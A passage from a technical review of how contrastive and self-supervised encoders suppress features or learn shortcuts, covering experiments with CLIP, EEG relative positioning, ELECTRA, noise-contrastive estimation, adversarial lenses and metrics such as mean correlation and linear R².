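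They fine-tuned CLIP, a large model already trained to match images with text, and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. They used two standard datasets with five captions per picture. When each picture had a unique number, both models matched test images and captions perfectly as long as the numbers were present. Without the numbers, VSE++ scored zero. CLIP scored lower than it had before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had damaged its existing abilities.

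The damage came from having the same number on both an image and its caption. When Bleeker and colleagues put the numbers only on the images or only in the captions, CLIP's scores did not fall and VSE++'s fell only slightly. This rules out the possibility that the digits did harm merely by hiding part of the picture or disrupting the text encoder. Models trained on numbers with more bits did worse once the numbers were removed. A number that was the same for every picture had no effect on CLIP.

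IFM and latent target decoding each reduced the damage only partly. Latent target decoding adds a loss for predicting another language model's representation of the caption. On ordinary captions without numbers, it did not improve the fine-tuned CLIP, perhaps because CLIP already represented the relevant features.

Bleeker and colleagues also state a theorem that contrastive learning with several captions per image never produces a representation containing everything the captions describe. Suppose one caption mentions a red car and another says the car is on a street. They argue that training on the first caption suppresses the street, because the image encoder keeps only what the image shares with that caption. Their claim seems too strong, because it assumes that each training step removes everything the current caption doesn't mention, and they acknowledge that the loss doesn't explicitly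 require this. Training also uses all the captions in turn, so forgetting the street would raise the loss on the second caption.

### Captions that mention a feature without requiring it

The numbers in those experiments were artificial, but an ordinary training set can have a similar effect. Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, attached an audio encoder to a frozen vision-language model with two billion parameters and trained the encoder to match recordings with captions. Adding a large set of spoken words and read speech raised accuracy at recognising keywords from 13.3 to 89.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy at recognising emotion in speech from 34.8 to 21.1 per cent. Telling the new recordings apart mostly required recognising the words, and tone of voice hardly mattered.

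Tonmoy found 29,428 recordings whose captions mentioned emotion, but fine-tuning on them left emotion accuracy at 21.0 per cent. The model could probably match a caption such as "a man yelling and ducks in the background" to its recording using the ducks alone. Fine-tuning instead on 7,442 clips in which actors spoke the same twelve sentences with different emotions raised emotion accuracy to 50.8 per cent, though keyword accuracy fell by about five points.

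That comparison changed both the recordings and the captions, and the emotion test used actors speaking matched sentences. In a more informative second experiment, Tonmoy kept the 29,428 recordings but replaced their 25,392 different captions with 16 that described only the emotional tone. Emotion accuracy rose from 22.1 to 31.0 per cent, and all three runs with the new captions scored higher than any of the three with the original captions. On a test with less scripted speech, the gain was only about two points. Grouping recordings of similar scenes into the same batch, without changing their captions, did not help.

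Tonmoy concludes that duplicate captions matter more than similar ones. But a model cannot learn emotion from the duplicates themselves, because nothing in the text distinguishes two recordings with the same caption. The duplicates are a sign that the captions no longer describe ducks or trains, and so differ mainly in emotion. The experiment shows that mentioning a feature in the training text may have little effect when easier cues already identify the match. It does not show that a model would learn emotion without supervision, because the new captions act much like labels.

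A feature that the contrastive loss doesn't require is at risk, but training may still preserve it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the encoder learned a 20-pixel digit alongside a 40-pixel one that could probably have identified the pair by itself. Tonmoy also claims that a contrastive loss encodes an attribute only when the negatives cannot be separated without it, but this experiment suggests that the claim is too strong as a general rule.

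### Does the effect persist at scale?

Suppression has appeared in encoders trained on ImageNet, in a fine-tuned CLIP and in an audio encoder trained on 888,800 recordings, so it is not confined to tiny networks. But Bleeker and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on comparatively small datasets, and Tonmoy kept the large base model frozen. Neither trained a large image-text model from scratch on web data with and without a competing cue, which would be needed to measure how much suppression remains at that scale.

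A larger dataset does not remove the solutions that suppress a feature, because Proposition 1 already assumes unlimited data and infinitely many negatives. Larger batches help slowly, since doubling the number of candidates raises the ceiling by only one bit. Wider encoders leave room for more features, although Xue and colleagues' second theorem describes cues for which width is not enough. But few web images have a cue as easy to use as a serial number repeated in the caption. Captions emphasise different things, and a cue that identifies one picture may be useless for the next, so training favours learning many features. Experiments with added numbers therefore probably overstate how much feature suppression ordinary captions would cause.

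## How hard should the task be made?

Designers rarely control what their data contain, but they choose which pieces of data the network has to tell apart. This choice determines how well the network can do the task using a single easy feature. The difficulty of an auxiliary task is the error of a classifier that uses only the easiest feature, rather than the error of the trained network. Heavy blurring, for example, raises the trained network's error without making the encoder any more likely to represent the intended variables.

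### The settings that control difficulty

| Setting | Easier task | Harder task | What else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of segments | Very different segments | Similar segments | How precisely limited data can determine the sources |
| Length of segments | A few long ones | Many short ones | Number of equations for the sources, and whether each source stays constant within a segment |
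| Length of the window the encoder receives | Long | Short | Whether a slow process shows up in one window |
| Time gap between near and far windows | "Near" very close, "far" very distant | Wide "near" range | Whether "near" pairs mix different states |
| Information that two views share | Large overlap, same colours | Distant patches, altered colours | Which features appear in both views |
| Source of negatives | Other recordings | The same recording | Whether a recording's constants help |
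| Noise distribution | Far from the data | Close to the data | How precisely the classifier can estimate a density |

A longer input window can make the task much easier. The MEG encoder in Hyvärinen and Morioka's experiment received the readings at a single instant. If it had received $n$ independent readings at once, the distance between segment means, in standard deviations, would have grown by a factor of $\sqrt n$. A source whose mean shifts by one standard deviation between segments would shift by four with a window of 16 readings. Neighbouring readings in a real recording are correlated, so the distance grows more slowly, but a window of several seconds can still make a hard task easy.

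Most of these settings strengthen or weaken all features together. The source of negatives is more selective, because drawing them from the same recording makes only the features that stay constant throughout that recording useless for the task. Temperature and the hardness of the negatives also affect which features the model learns, as the experiments with shape, colour and texture showed. So does the length of a recording relative to how long its noise lasts.

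### A predicted curve for segment classification

The curve described here is a prediction, because nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies segment separation in TCL over a wide range and measures how well the encoder recovers the sources. Jiang's preprint comes closest, but even its most separated segments overlap considerably.

If the segments are all alike, recovery should be no better than with an untrained network. If they differ moderately, training should recover every source that changes between segments. Once one source separates the segments almost perfectly, training should no longer recover the weaker ones.

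The three-segment example can put rough numbers on this. Suppose that source 1 moves by $s$ standard deviations at each boundary and source 2 by $s/4$, so that both changes grow together. For two neighbouring segments, source 2 then prevents a share of errors equal to

$$Q\!\left(\frac{s}{2}\right)-Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{17}\,s}{8}\right).$$

The table gives the results per 10,000 points (the author's own calculation).

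| Step of source 1 | Step of source 2 | Errors with source 1 alone | Errors that source 2 prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 4,013 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 3,085 | 54 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1,587 | 73 |
| 4 | 1 | 228 | 31 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

Source 2 moves 16 times as far in the last row as in the second, but it prevents far fewer errors. If source 1 moves $r$ times as far as source 2, the benefit peaks at

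$$s^2=4r^2\ln\!\left(1+\frac{1}{r^2}\right).$$

For any $r$ of one or more, this puts the peak where source 1 alone misclassifies between 16 and 20 per cent of points. If cross-entropy is the measure instead, the peak in this example moves to a step of about 2.4, where source 1 alone misclassifies about 11 per cent.

These percentages apply to two Gaussian segments and an ideal classifier, so for real recordings the general shape should be more reliable than the position of the peak. The full classifier's accuracy rises from the top row to the bottom, so it doesn't show when source 2 has passed its peak.

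### Views that share too much or too little

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured a curve of this kind for images in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* They varied how much information the two members of a positive pair share, and estimated it with the InfoNCE bound on mutual information, which is the logarithm of the number of candidates, minus the loss. With a fixed number of candidates, this estimate rises by exactly as much as the auxiliary loss falls, so their plots show how the quality of the representation varies with success at the auxiliary task.

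In one experiment, Tian and colleagues used two patches of 64 by 64 pixels from the same high-resolution photograph as the two views. They moved the second patch diagonally away from the first, by between 64 and 384 pixels in each direction. They trained a small network at each distance and used a linear probe to classify the objects in two other image collections. As the distance grew, the patches shared less information, and probe accuracy rose and then fell. Accuracy on both collections was highest at 128 pixels, where the gap between the patches was as wide as a patch.

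Standard alterations of ImageNet photographs gave the same shape. Contrastive methods often crop each view at random, with each crop covering at least a set share of the picture. The best minimum was 0.2. Lowering it to 0.08, the usual value in supervised training, made the task harder but could reduce probe accuracy by more than one percentage point. The researchers also varied the strength of random colour changes from 0.125 to 2.5, and about 1.0 worked best. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) likewise reports a parabolic relationship, in which representations are poor when the views preserve or hide too much information.

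However, the amount of shared information alone doesn't predict the result. In another experiment, Tian and colleagues used a blurred copy of each image as one view and the fine detail removed by the blur as the other. The two views shared the most information at a blur setting of 0.7. Increasing the blur from there raised probe accuracy to a peak at 1.0 before lowering it, while decreasing the blur lowered accuracy from the start. Both changes reduced the shared information, but increasing the blur at first removed mostly information irrelevant to the probe's task.

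Tian and colleagues explain the curve with what they call the InfoMin principle. If $y$ is the label that the designer eventually wants to predict from $x$, the best views $v_1$ and $v_2$ satisfy

$$I(v_1;v_2)=I(v_1;y)=I(v_2;y)=I(x;y).$$

The views should share everything that helps to predict $y$ and nothing else. If they share less, the representation lacks useful information, and if they share more, it includes irrelevant detail that can make a later classifier generalise worse.

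The proof assumes that the encoder keeps all the information the views share. If it did, sharing an additional feature could add clutter but never remove a useful one. Tian and colleagues' own experiment with moving digits shows that real encoders do not behave this way.

Each video in that experiment showed a handwritten digit moving over a still photograph. The first view was ten frames of the video. The second was a single image. To make it, the researchers took a later frame, kept some of three factors (the digit, its position and the background) and replaced the others at random. The network had to match the two views among 128 candidates. The table shows the errors of linear probes.

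| What the views share | Digit errors (%) | Background errors (%) | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| Background and digit | 88.2 | 53.9 | 16.3 |
| Background and position | 88.8 | 53.8 | 15.9 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |
| Supervised training | 3.4 | 45.3 | 0.93 |

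When the views shared the background as well as the digit, digit errors rose from 16.8 per cent to almost 90 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The digit was just as useful for finding the match as before, but the network no longer needed it, probably because a photograph is nearly unique among 128 candidates. Similarly, the position error rose from 3.95 to 13.7 pixels when the views shared the digit as well as the position. Too much shared information can therefore do much more damage than the clutter in Tian and colleagues' theory.

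For ordinary photographs, the image tasks of the time seem to have been too easy. When Tian and colleagues added stronger alterations one after another without changing anything else, probe accuracy on ImageNet kept improving, and they never reached the peak.

### Near and far windows in EEG

Banville, Chehab and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the structure of clinical EEG signals with self-supervised learning*, varied difficulty in a task much closer to segment classification. In their "relative positioning" task, a network receives two windows of EEG and predicts whether they are close together in time. With $t$ and $t'$ as the starting times, the label is

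$$y=\begin{cases}\ \ \,1 & \text{if } |t-t'|\le\tau_{\text{pos}},\\ -1 & \text{if } |t-t'|>\tau_{\text{neg}},\end{cases}$$

and the method ignores pairs in between. The same encoder processes both windows, and a linear classifier receives the absolute differences between the two representations. The hope is that nearby windows usually come from the same stage of sleep and distant ones often don't.

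Banville and colleagues used 30-second windows from 993 overnight recordings and tested the frozen encoder on predicting which of five sleep stages a window belonged to. They first set the two limits equal and varied them together from half a minute to two hours, then varied $\tau_{\text{neg}}$ separately. They repeated this with shorter windows and limits on 2,990 hospital recordings, where they tested the encoder on telling normal recordings from abnormal ones.

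Widening the "near" range always made the auxiliary task harder, because more of the positive pairs looked different, but sleep-stage accuracy stayed roughly constant for ranges below 20 minutes. Moving the "far" windows further away generally made the auxiliary task easier but had no consistent effect on probe results. On the hospital recordings, accuracy fell once the near range exceeded 30 seconds and rose again beyond two minutes, a pattern that no simple account of difficulty predicts.

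The source of the negatives mattered more. Taking far windows from other recordings made sleep staging worse but improved detection of abnormal recordings. Banville and colleagues convincingly explain that sleep stages change within a night, so the encoder has to tell apart windows from one person, whereas a diagnosis applies to the whole recording, so whatever distinguishes one recording from another may be useful. They found a similar difference between the tasks with contrastive predictive coding, Van den Oord and colleagues' method of picking out the true future. Changing the source of negatives changed the sleep staging result by only 0.6 points. For abnormal recordings, accuracy was 80.4 per cent with negatives from all recordings and 74.1 per cent with negatives from the same recording.

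The negatives that helped with diagnosis probably also led the encoder to recognise equipment. Its representations of the hospital recordings formed separate clusters, each containing mostly recordings from certain years with a certain number of original channels. The encoder received the same 21 channels from every recording, so it must have picked up other traces of how the hospital collected the data. Such traces could raise the probe's score if patients recorded on some machines were more often ill.

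With some settings of the window tasks, the network told the two kinds of example apart with 98 per cent accuracy, but high auxiliary accuracy did not reliably go with high accuracy on the later tasks. In contrastive predictive coding, predicting more future windows made the task harder and improved sleep staging. Researchers found the best-performing settings by trying many and comparing them on labelled recordings.

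A later paper, *Learning the relative composition of EEG signals using pairwise relative shift pretraining* (2025), trains an encoder on the relative positions of EEG patches. It reports better results than existing self-supervised strategies on several decoding tasks and attributes the improvement to learning long-range structure. Predicting how far apart two patches are can be harder than classifying them as near or far, but a steady drift in the equipment would help the encoder with both tasks.

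### A generator of false words

In text, the designer can control the task's difficulty by varying the quality of the fake tokens (words or pieces of words). In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) hid about 15 per cent of the tokens in each passage and used a small language model, the generator, to fill the gaps. A second network, the discriminator, then classified every token as original or replaced. After training, they discarded the generator and kept the discriminator as the encoder.

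Unless the generator produces plausible substitutes, its words are obviously out of place, and the discriminator can catch them without understanding much of the passage. Clark and colleagues varied the generator's layer sizes and tried a crude version that sampled words by frequency alone. They trained every combination for 500,000 steps and compared scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Scores were highest when the generator was a quarter to half the size of the discriminator.

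Small generators need less computation per step, so training for an equal number of steps puts them at a disadvantage. Saved computation therefore can't fully explain the result. Clark and colleagues speculate that a strong generator makes the task too hard, and that the discriminator may then spend much of its capacity on modelling the generator instead of the language. A stronger generator also restores the original word more often, and Clark and colleagues count such words as original, so there are fewer fakes to find. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

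They also tried training the generator first and then freezing it while the discriminator trained. The discriminator sometimes learned only to label every token "original", the more common answer, unless it started from the generator's weights. Training both together avoided this, perhaps because the generator starts out weak and improves along with the discriminator. A version that trained the generator to fool the discriminator beat BERT but did worse than the ordinary version, partly because its generator was worse at filling gaps and made less varied choices.

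ELECTRA scores 85.1 on GLUE, compared with 82.2 for a BERT model of similar size trained with equal computation. Clark and colleagues think ELECTRA is efficient mainly because its discriminator learns from all the tokens, while BERT learns only from the hidden ones, so the advantage should not be credited to the difficulty of the task alone.

### Why the hardest task is not the best

If easy tasks teach too little, one response is to make the task as hard as possible, which in noise-contrastive estimation means using noise with exactly the same distribution as the data. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) tested this common advice in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* by asking which noise gives the smallest mean squared error in the model's parameters for a given total number of samples.

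Their answer depends on the score $g(x)$, the derivative of the log density at $x$ with respect to the parameter. The score is large where a small change in the parameter changes the density a lot. For one parameter, the best noise is

$$p_N(x)\ \propto\ p_D(x)\,\lvert g(x)\rvert.$$

Chehab and colleagues prove this in two limits, one where the noise is nearly identical to the data and one where noise samples vastly outnumber data samples. For a Gaussian with mean zero and unknown variance $\theta$, the formula becomes

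$$p_N(x)\ \propto\ \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\theta}\right)\lvert x^2-\theta\rvert.$$

This noise avoids points exactly one standard deviation from the centre, because a small change in the variance hardly alters the density there. It puts more samples near the centre and in the tails, where the same change alters the density more.

If the noise must also be Gaussian, and there are as many noise samples as data samples, the best noise variance is 3.84 times that of the data. Even in this simple case, then, the best task is hard but not impossible. An ideal classifier would misclassify about 34 per cent of the samples (the author's own calculation), compared with 50 per cent if the noise matched the data.

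With equal numbers of data and noise samples, though, matching the noise to the data gives only twice the smallest error that any unbiased estimator could achieve with the same data. In later work, Chehab and colleagues found one case where matching noise is optimal, which is when only the normalising constant is unknown. Lee and colleagues' result for high dimensions showed that noise too different from the data can increase the error far more.

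Noise that matches the data is tolerable in noise-contrastive estimation but not when training an encoder. In noise-contrastive estimation, the classifier's score must equal the model's log density minus the known log density of the noise. If the noise matches the data, the classifier can give every sample a probability of one half only when the model's density is correct, so reaching chance level determines the parameters. The classifier in TCL has no such restriction and can ignore the encoder when the segments are identical, so the encoder learns nothing from a task on which no classifier can beat chance.

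Tian and colleagues trained a network to design the views and found that minimising shared information can lower accuracy. The network transformed the colours of each image so that the two views would share as little information as possible, and a contrastive encoder was then trained on these views. When the images began in a colour format that separates brightness from colour, this lowered probe accuracy from 86.6 to 84.3 per cent. Accuracy was 87.0 per cent when the network also had to keep both views useful for predicting some known labels. When the images began in ordinary red, green and blue, the version without labels gave very unstable results, while the version with labels raised accuracy from 81.5 to 86.0 per cent. Without labels, the network had no signal for which shared information to keep.

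Another problem with very hard negatives is that many of them may not be true negatives. In the sleep data that Banville and colleagues used, the stages are so unequal in length that two windows drawn at random from the whole collection share a stage about 26 per cent of the time (calculated for this report from their counts). An encoder that perfectly represented the sleep stage and nothing else would give such a pair identical representations, even when the method labelled the pair as non-matching. Selecting the negatives with the most similar representations raises the share of these false negatives, and training starts to push apart windows from the same stage.

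Tonekaboni, Eytan and Goldenberg (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning for Time Series with Temporal Neighborhood Coding*, tried to correct for this. Their example is a hospital patient who becomes critically ill and later returns to a stable state, so that two distant windows show the same condition. They treat distant windows as unlabelled instead of negative. If $D$ is the predicted probability that two windows are neighbours, a distant pair contributes

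$$-(1-w)\log(1-D)-w\log D$$

to the loss, where $w$ is the estimated probability that a distant window shares the state of the first. With $w=0$, this is the usual loss for a negative. With $w=0.26$, the best constant prediction is 0.26 instead of zero, so the network is no longer under pressure to find a difference in every pair. The designer has to estimate $w$ from prior knowledge or tune it.

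Positive pairs can be false as well. Tonekaboni and colleagues warn that a neighbourhood that is too wide covers several states, so the encoder cannot learn to distinguish them. If it is too narrow, the windows overlap, and the encoder learns only what the overlapping part contains. Their method widens the neighbourhood of each window step by step until a statistical test no longer supports the assumption that the signal is stationary (that its statistical properties stay constant). This adapts the range to the recording, but the test cannot distinguish a change in the patient from a change in the sensor.

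### A procedure for choosing the difficulty

These results suggest a way to tune an auxiliary task, though nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. **Measure the suspected easy feature.** Train a small classifier on the auxiliary task using that feature alone. For a resting MEG recording, the feature could be each sensor's slowly drifting baseline. For a video, it could be the average of all frames, which keeps a fixed background and blurs whatever moves.
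2. **Compare it with a network that receives everything.** The difference between the two losses on held-out data estimates how much the other features can contribute. If it is close to zero, training has little reason to represent them. A large difference is necessary but not sufficient, because a second unwanted feature may account for it.
3. **Make the task harder until the easy feature leaves substantial error.** This may mean shorter windows, more similar segments, less overlap between views or negatives from the same recording. In the two-source calculation, an error of roughly 10 to 20 per cent was best for a choice between two segments, which is a reasonable place to start. The full network should still do clearly better than both the easy feature and chance.
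4. **Train encoders at several settings and choose by what they represent.** On simulated data, measure how well they recover the known sources. On real data, use a probe for an intended variable, with labels from recordings that the encoder has not seen and, if possible, from different equipment. Keep some labelled recordings aside for the final test, since trying many settings on the same labels makes the winner look better than it is.

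Neither auxiliary accuracy nor how neatly the representations cluster is a good substitute for testing them on the downstream task. *eMargin* (Shamba, Bach and Taylor, 2025) changed a contrastive loss to push neighbouring moments apart whenever the raw signals differed enough. On ECG recordings, its representations formed more compact and better separated clusters than those of eight rival methods. However, a linear probe trained on them identified the heart's rhythm correctly only 62.4 per cent of the time, compared with 65.5 per cent for an untrained encoder and 77.7 per cent for the best rival. The paper concludes that good clustering scores do not imply useful representations. An untrained encoder is easy to test, and a setting that does no better than one is not worth using.

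The procedure needs either labels or a realistic simulation. A probe needs far fewer labels than full supervised training, so self-supervised learning still reduces the labeling required. Without any check on the intended variables, there is no way to tell whether a task is too easy or too hard.

Tuning also has limits. Lowering the separation weakens the intended sources along with the easy one, so a source that changes a hundred times less than a drift may have almost no effect at any setting. Making the task harder overall also doesn't help with a feature that stays perfectly informative, such as a label stamped into each segment or a background that identifies every video. The designer has to remove that feature or compare only examples that share it.

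## How is a shortcut detected and removed?

The auxiliary task's own score is a poor way to detect a shortcut. In the jigsaw experiment, the most harmful shortcut raised puzzle accuracy by only two points. A very good score can also mislead. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) added a different watermark to the top-left corner of each CIFAR-10 image, and SimCLR's loss quickly fell to zero, which someone unaware of the watermarks would have taken as a success.

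Minimising the loss perfectly can still produce the wrong encoder. Zaliaduonis and colleagues study what they call the diversity condition, which requires that, from almost any starting point $z$, a positive partner can fall in every region of latent space that occurs in the data. A video with a fixed background violates this condition because no positive pair joins two different backgrounds.

These theorems assume latent variables spread evenly over a sphere and infinitely many negatives. If a point's positive partner can fall anywhere on the sphere, with nearer positions more likely, every encoder that minimises InfoNCE recovers the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection. If the partner can fall on only part of the sphere, an encoder that distorts the latent variables can have a strictly lower loss than any encoder that preserves them, in which case choosing the encoder with the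 lowest loss would mean choosing a distorted representation.

### Checks in order of cost

The check that takes the least compute compares the trained encoder with the same network given random weights, so it needs no further training of the encoder. The designer fits a probe for the intended variable to the output of each. If the trained encoder does no better, training has added nothing that this probe can use, as happened with the ball in Pong. If it does better, training has helped, but the probe may be relying on a nuisance variable that is correlated with the intended one.

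A probe for the nuisance is almost as easy to run, because most recordings come with a session number, a date or a device name. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) deals with similar metadata traces in vision encoders, including traces of the camera. If the probes can recover the session but not the brain state from an encoder's features, the encoder has probably taken a shortcut. If they can recover both, the encoder may be perfectly usable, although a later classifier could still rely on the session instead of the brain state. Training the brain-state probe on some sessions and testing it on others would expose that problem.

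When a probe fails to detect a nuisance variable, the representation may still encode it. Van den Oord and colleagues' probe with a hidden layer found phone information that their linear probe had missed, and a linear probe can miss a nuisance variable in the same way. Probing also can't test for a nuisance variable that wasn't recorded.

Removing the suspected cue and retraining costs a full training run. It also gives much better evidence of cause, because the two encoders differ only in whether the cue was available. If auxiliary accuracy falls and the probe for the intended variable improves, the cue was a shortcut. If auxiliary accuracy falls and the probe doesn't improve, there are at least three possibilities:

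- The cue was harmless.
- Another cue took its place.
- The edit damaged something useful.

A control edit, such as Bleeker and colleagues' numbers on the images alone, can show whether the edit itself did the damage.

Removing the cue only from the test data, without retraining, does not show what the encoder would have learned without the cue. A drop in auxiliary accuracy suggests that the classifier relied on the cue, but accuracy could also drop because the edited inputs differ from the training data.

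Building a test that the cue cannot solve takes more thought. Sentence-order prediction was such a test when the cue was topic. For images, Minderer and colleagues used pictures whose shape indicates one category and whose texture indicates another. A classifier trained on SimCLR's representation relied on shape in only 28.9 per cent of its decisions. The encoder may still have captured shape, because the classifier was trained on ordinary pictures, where texture also works. A new probe trained on the conflicting pictures would show whether the encoder lacked shape or the classifier did not use it.

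The most demanding check is to simulate data from known sources and measure how well the encoder recovers each one. This is the only check in which the designer knows every variable that the representation should contain. Good recovery shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it can't show that a real recording meets them. Planting an artificial cue in real data tests only whether the method is vulnerable to that kind of cue, and the real data may contain a different kind.

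### Mean correlation and linear R²

The usual recovery score is the mean correlation coefficient. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces it to Hyvärinen and Morioka's paper on TCL. To compute it, one correlates every true source with every recovered feature, ignores the signs, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and takes the average:

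$$\text{MCC}=\frac1d\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big|\operatorname{corr}\big(z_i,\hat z_{\pi(i)}\big)\big|.$$

Here $\hat z_1,\dots,\hat z_d$ are the recovered features and $\pi$ is a pairing. The score does not depend on the order, sign or scale of the features, which the theory leaves open, but it does depend on linear mixing. *Robust contrastive learning and nonlinear ICA in the presence of outliers* (Sasaki, Takenouchi and colleagues, 2019) notes that TCL recovers the functions $q(z_i)$ only up to a linear transformation, which linear ICA can then remove. Without that step, a good TCL encoder could get a low score. The comparison should also use $q(z_i)$ in place of $z_i$.

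Linear $R^2$ avoids the problem of mixing. One fits a linear regression from all the features to each source and measures, on new data, the share of the source's variance that it explains:

$$R_i^2=1-\frac{\sum_t (z_{i,t}-\tilde z_{i,t})^2}{\sum_t (z_{i,t}-\bar z_i)^2},$$

where $\tilde z_{i,t}$ is the regression's prediction at time $t$ and $\bar z_i$ is the source's average. A value of one means perfect prediction, and zero means no better than always guessing the average. This score can't tell a representation with one source per feature from one in which every feature blends all the sources, so it suits theorems that promise recovery only up to a linear transformation.

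Averaging over sources can hide the failure that a shortcut causes. Suppose an encoder recovers four of five sources with a correlation of 0.98 and the fifth with 0.10. The mean is 0.80, the same as for an encoder that recovers all five with a correlation of about 0.80. Average $R^2$ hides the failure too. It is 0.77 if each source can be read only from its own feature. With 20 sources, 19 recovered at 0.98 and one missing, the mean correlation is still 0.93.

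The remedy is to report the score of every source, or at least the lowest. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) likewise defines a representation as suppressing features, relative to a chosen list of targets, if its error is above zero for even one of them. Some error is inevitable with finite data, so in practice this definition needs a threshold. Levinsson and Wang search for the weighted sum of sources that is predicted worst, which also detects a poorly predicted combination that no single source's score would reveal.

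The scores themselves can be misleading. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) computed representations directly from known factors instead of training encoders, so any misleading result had to come from the score. When a representation kept only one of ten independent factors, mean correlation was still a perfect 1.0, because the version they tested averages only over matched pairs. Linear $R^2$ correctly fell to about 0.1. The formula above avoids this error if missing features count as zero.

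Mean correlation can also be too low when a representation stores a factor as several numbers, such as its sine and cosine, because no single number matches the factor well. In that test, the score dropped from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the codes became more spread out, although the factors remained fully recoverable.

Small test sets create the opposite error. Joshi and colleagues scored pure noise and found a mean correlation of 0.83 when there were half as many features as samples. They advise distrusting the score once the number of features exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. But a higher ratio doesn't always produce a high noise score. Their own approximation for that score, $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$ for $m$ features and $n$ samples, gives only about 0.18 for 4,096 features and 500 samples, a ratio of about 8. Scoring random features on the same test set is safer than relying on a fixed ratio.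 This baseline differs from an untrained encoder, whose features still depend on the input and may carry real information about the sources.

Both scores can be misleading when the sources are correlated. Joshi and colleagues prove that mean correlation approaches one as the sources become perfectly correlated, even if every feature is a mixture. Linear $R^2$ is unaffected by mixing but can still make a lost source look present. If the lost source has a correlation of 0.9 with a recovered one, the regression explains 81 per cent of the lost source's variance even when the features contain no information specific to it. A simulation for detecting shortcuts should therefore use independent sources, or first subtract from each source the part that the others predict.

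### A network that looks for shortcuts

Comparing an encoder with an untrained one, or testing it on simulated sources, can show that something is missing but not which cue is responsible. The other checks need a suspected cue to test. Minderer and colleagues tried to automate the search for such cues. They placed a small image-editing network, called a lens, in front of the network that solves the auxiliary task. The lens learns to make the task harder while changing each image as little as possible. They reasoned that features that are easy for a network to exploit should also be easy for an adversary to find and remove.

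Write $a(x_i)$ for the altered version of image $x_i$, $F$ for the network that predicts the auxiliary label $y_i$, and $\ell$ for its loss. The two networks train together, with opposite aims:

$$F\ \text{minimises}\ \sum_i \ell\big(F(a(x_i)),y_i\big),$$

$$a\ \text{minimises}\ -\sum_i \ell\big(F(a(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_i\lVert x_i-a(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

The last term is the squared change in all the pixels, and a smaller $\lambda$ permits larger changes. For classification tasks, the lens can instead push $F$ towards the label to which $F$ currently assigns the lowest probability. The lens has 3.9 million parameters, about a sixth as many as $F$.

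The altered image may lack information that a later task needs, so in most of the experiments $F$ also trains on the original images, and the later classifier receives the representations of the original and altered images side by side. To keep the comparison fair, encoders without a lens supply two copies of their single representation.

In the first test, the rotation task with the artificial arrow, the lens learned to erase the arrow. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 categories rose from 17.8 to 76.8 per cent, compared with 81.8 per cent for images that never had an arrow. When the planted cue was a slight shift between colour channels, accuracy rose from 19.3 to 73.5 per cent.

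Minderer and colleagues then trained on four auxiliary tasks using ImageNet with no planted cue. One of these, the exemplar task, is to match altered copies of the same photograph. The table gives a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet categories and the lens's gain on Places205, a scene dataset.

| Auxiliary task | ImageNet, no lens (%) | ImageNet, lens (%) | Gain on Places205 (points) | What the lens mainly altered |
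|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 46.6 | 48.6 | 1.4 | Heads and feet of animals, text and watermarks |
| Exemplar | 43.7 | 46.1 | 1.2 | Colour of the whole picture |
| Patch position | 40.2 | 42.1 | 1.3 | Colour fringes at sharp edges |
| Jigsaw | 37.2 | 40.9 | 2.0 | Colours towards the borders, and edges in brightness |

The gains are small compared with those with the arrow, presumably because ordinary photographs contain weaker cues and the standard precautions had already removed some of them. The gains are consistent across tasks and much larger than the variation between the three runs of each experiment. The published figures are for the best of five values of $\lambda$, which favours the lens a little. But a simpler adversarial method, which changes each image in a single step along the gradient, was tuned over the same number of settings and did worse than the lens on every task.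 On Places205, it lowered accuracy for two of the four tasks.

The lens raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.1 to 3.6 points even with the altered images alone, so combining two representations doesn't explain the improvement either.

The last column of the table may be more useful to a designer than the gains. It confirms that chromatic aberration is a cue for patch position and suggests that the jigsaw network relied more on matching colours across tile borders. The same colour precautions may therefore help both tasks, but for different reasons.

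The alterations also revealed differences between datasets. Minderer and colleagues trained one lens for the rotation task on ImageNet and another on a million frames from YouTube videos. The pictures that the ImageNet lens changed most, compared with the YouTube lens, all showed dogs, which are overrepresented in ImageNet. The pictures that the YouTube lens changed most, compared with the ImageNet lens, mostly had strong horizontal and vertical edges, perhaps because many videos have black bars. The YouTube lens was also more sensitive to overlaid text, and it recovered about half of the ImageNet accuracy lost by training on video frames.

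The method's main weakness is that the lens alters whatever makes the task easy, including meaningful features such as a dog's head. Keeping the representation of the original image limits the damage, but someone still has to inspect the alterations and decide which features the project needs.

The penalty on pixel changes also determines which shortcuts the lens can remove. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the penalty is at most 300 for changing a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, but about 1,500 for tinting a whole picture of 224 by 224 pixels by 0.1 (the author's own calculation). Erasing an arrow therefore incurs a smaller penalty than removing a faint colour cast. This fits the results for patch position, where the lens could replace random colour dropping and, to some degree, the random shifts of the patches, but not the standardising of each patch's colours. Removing a background that fills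 the frame would also incur a large penalty.

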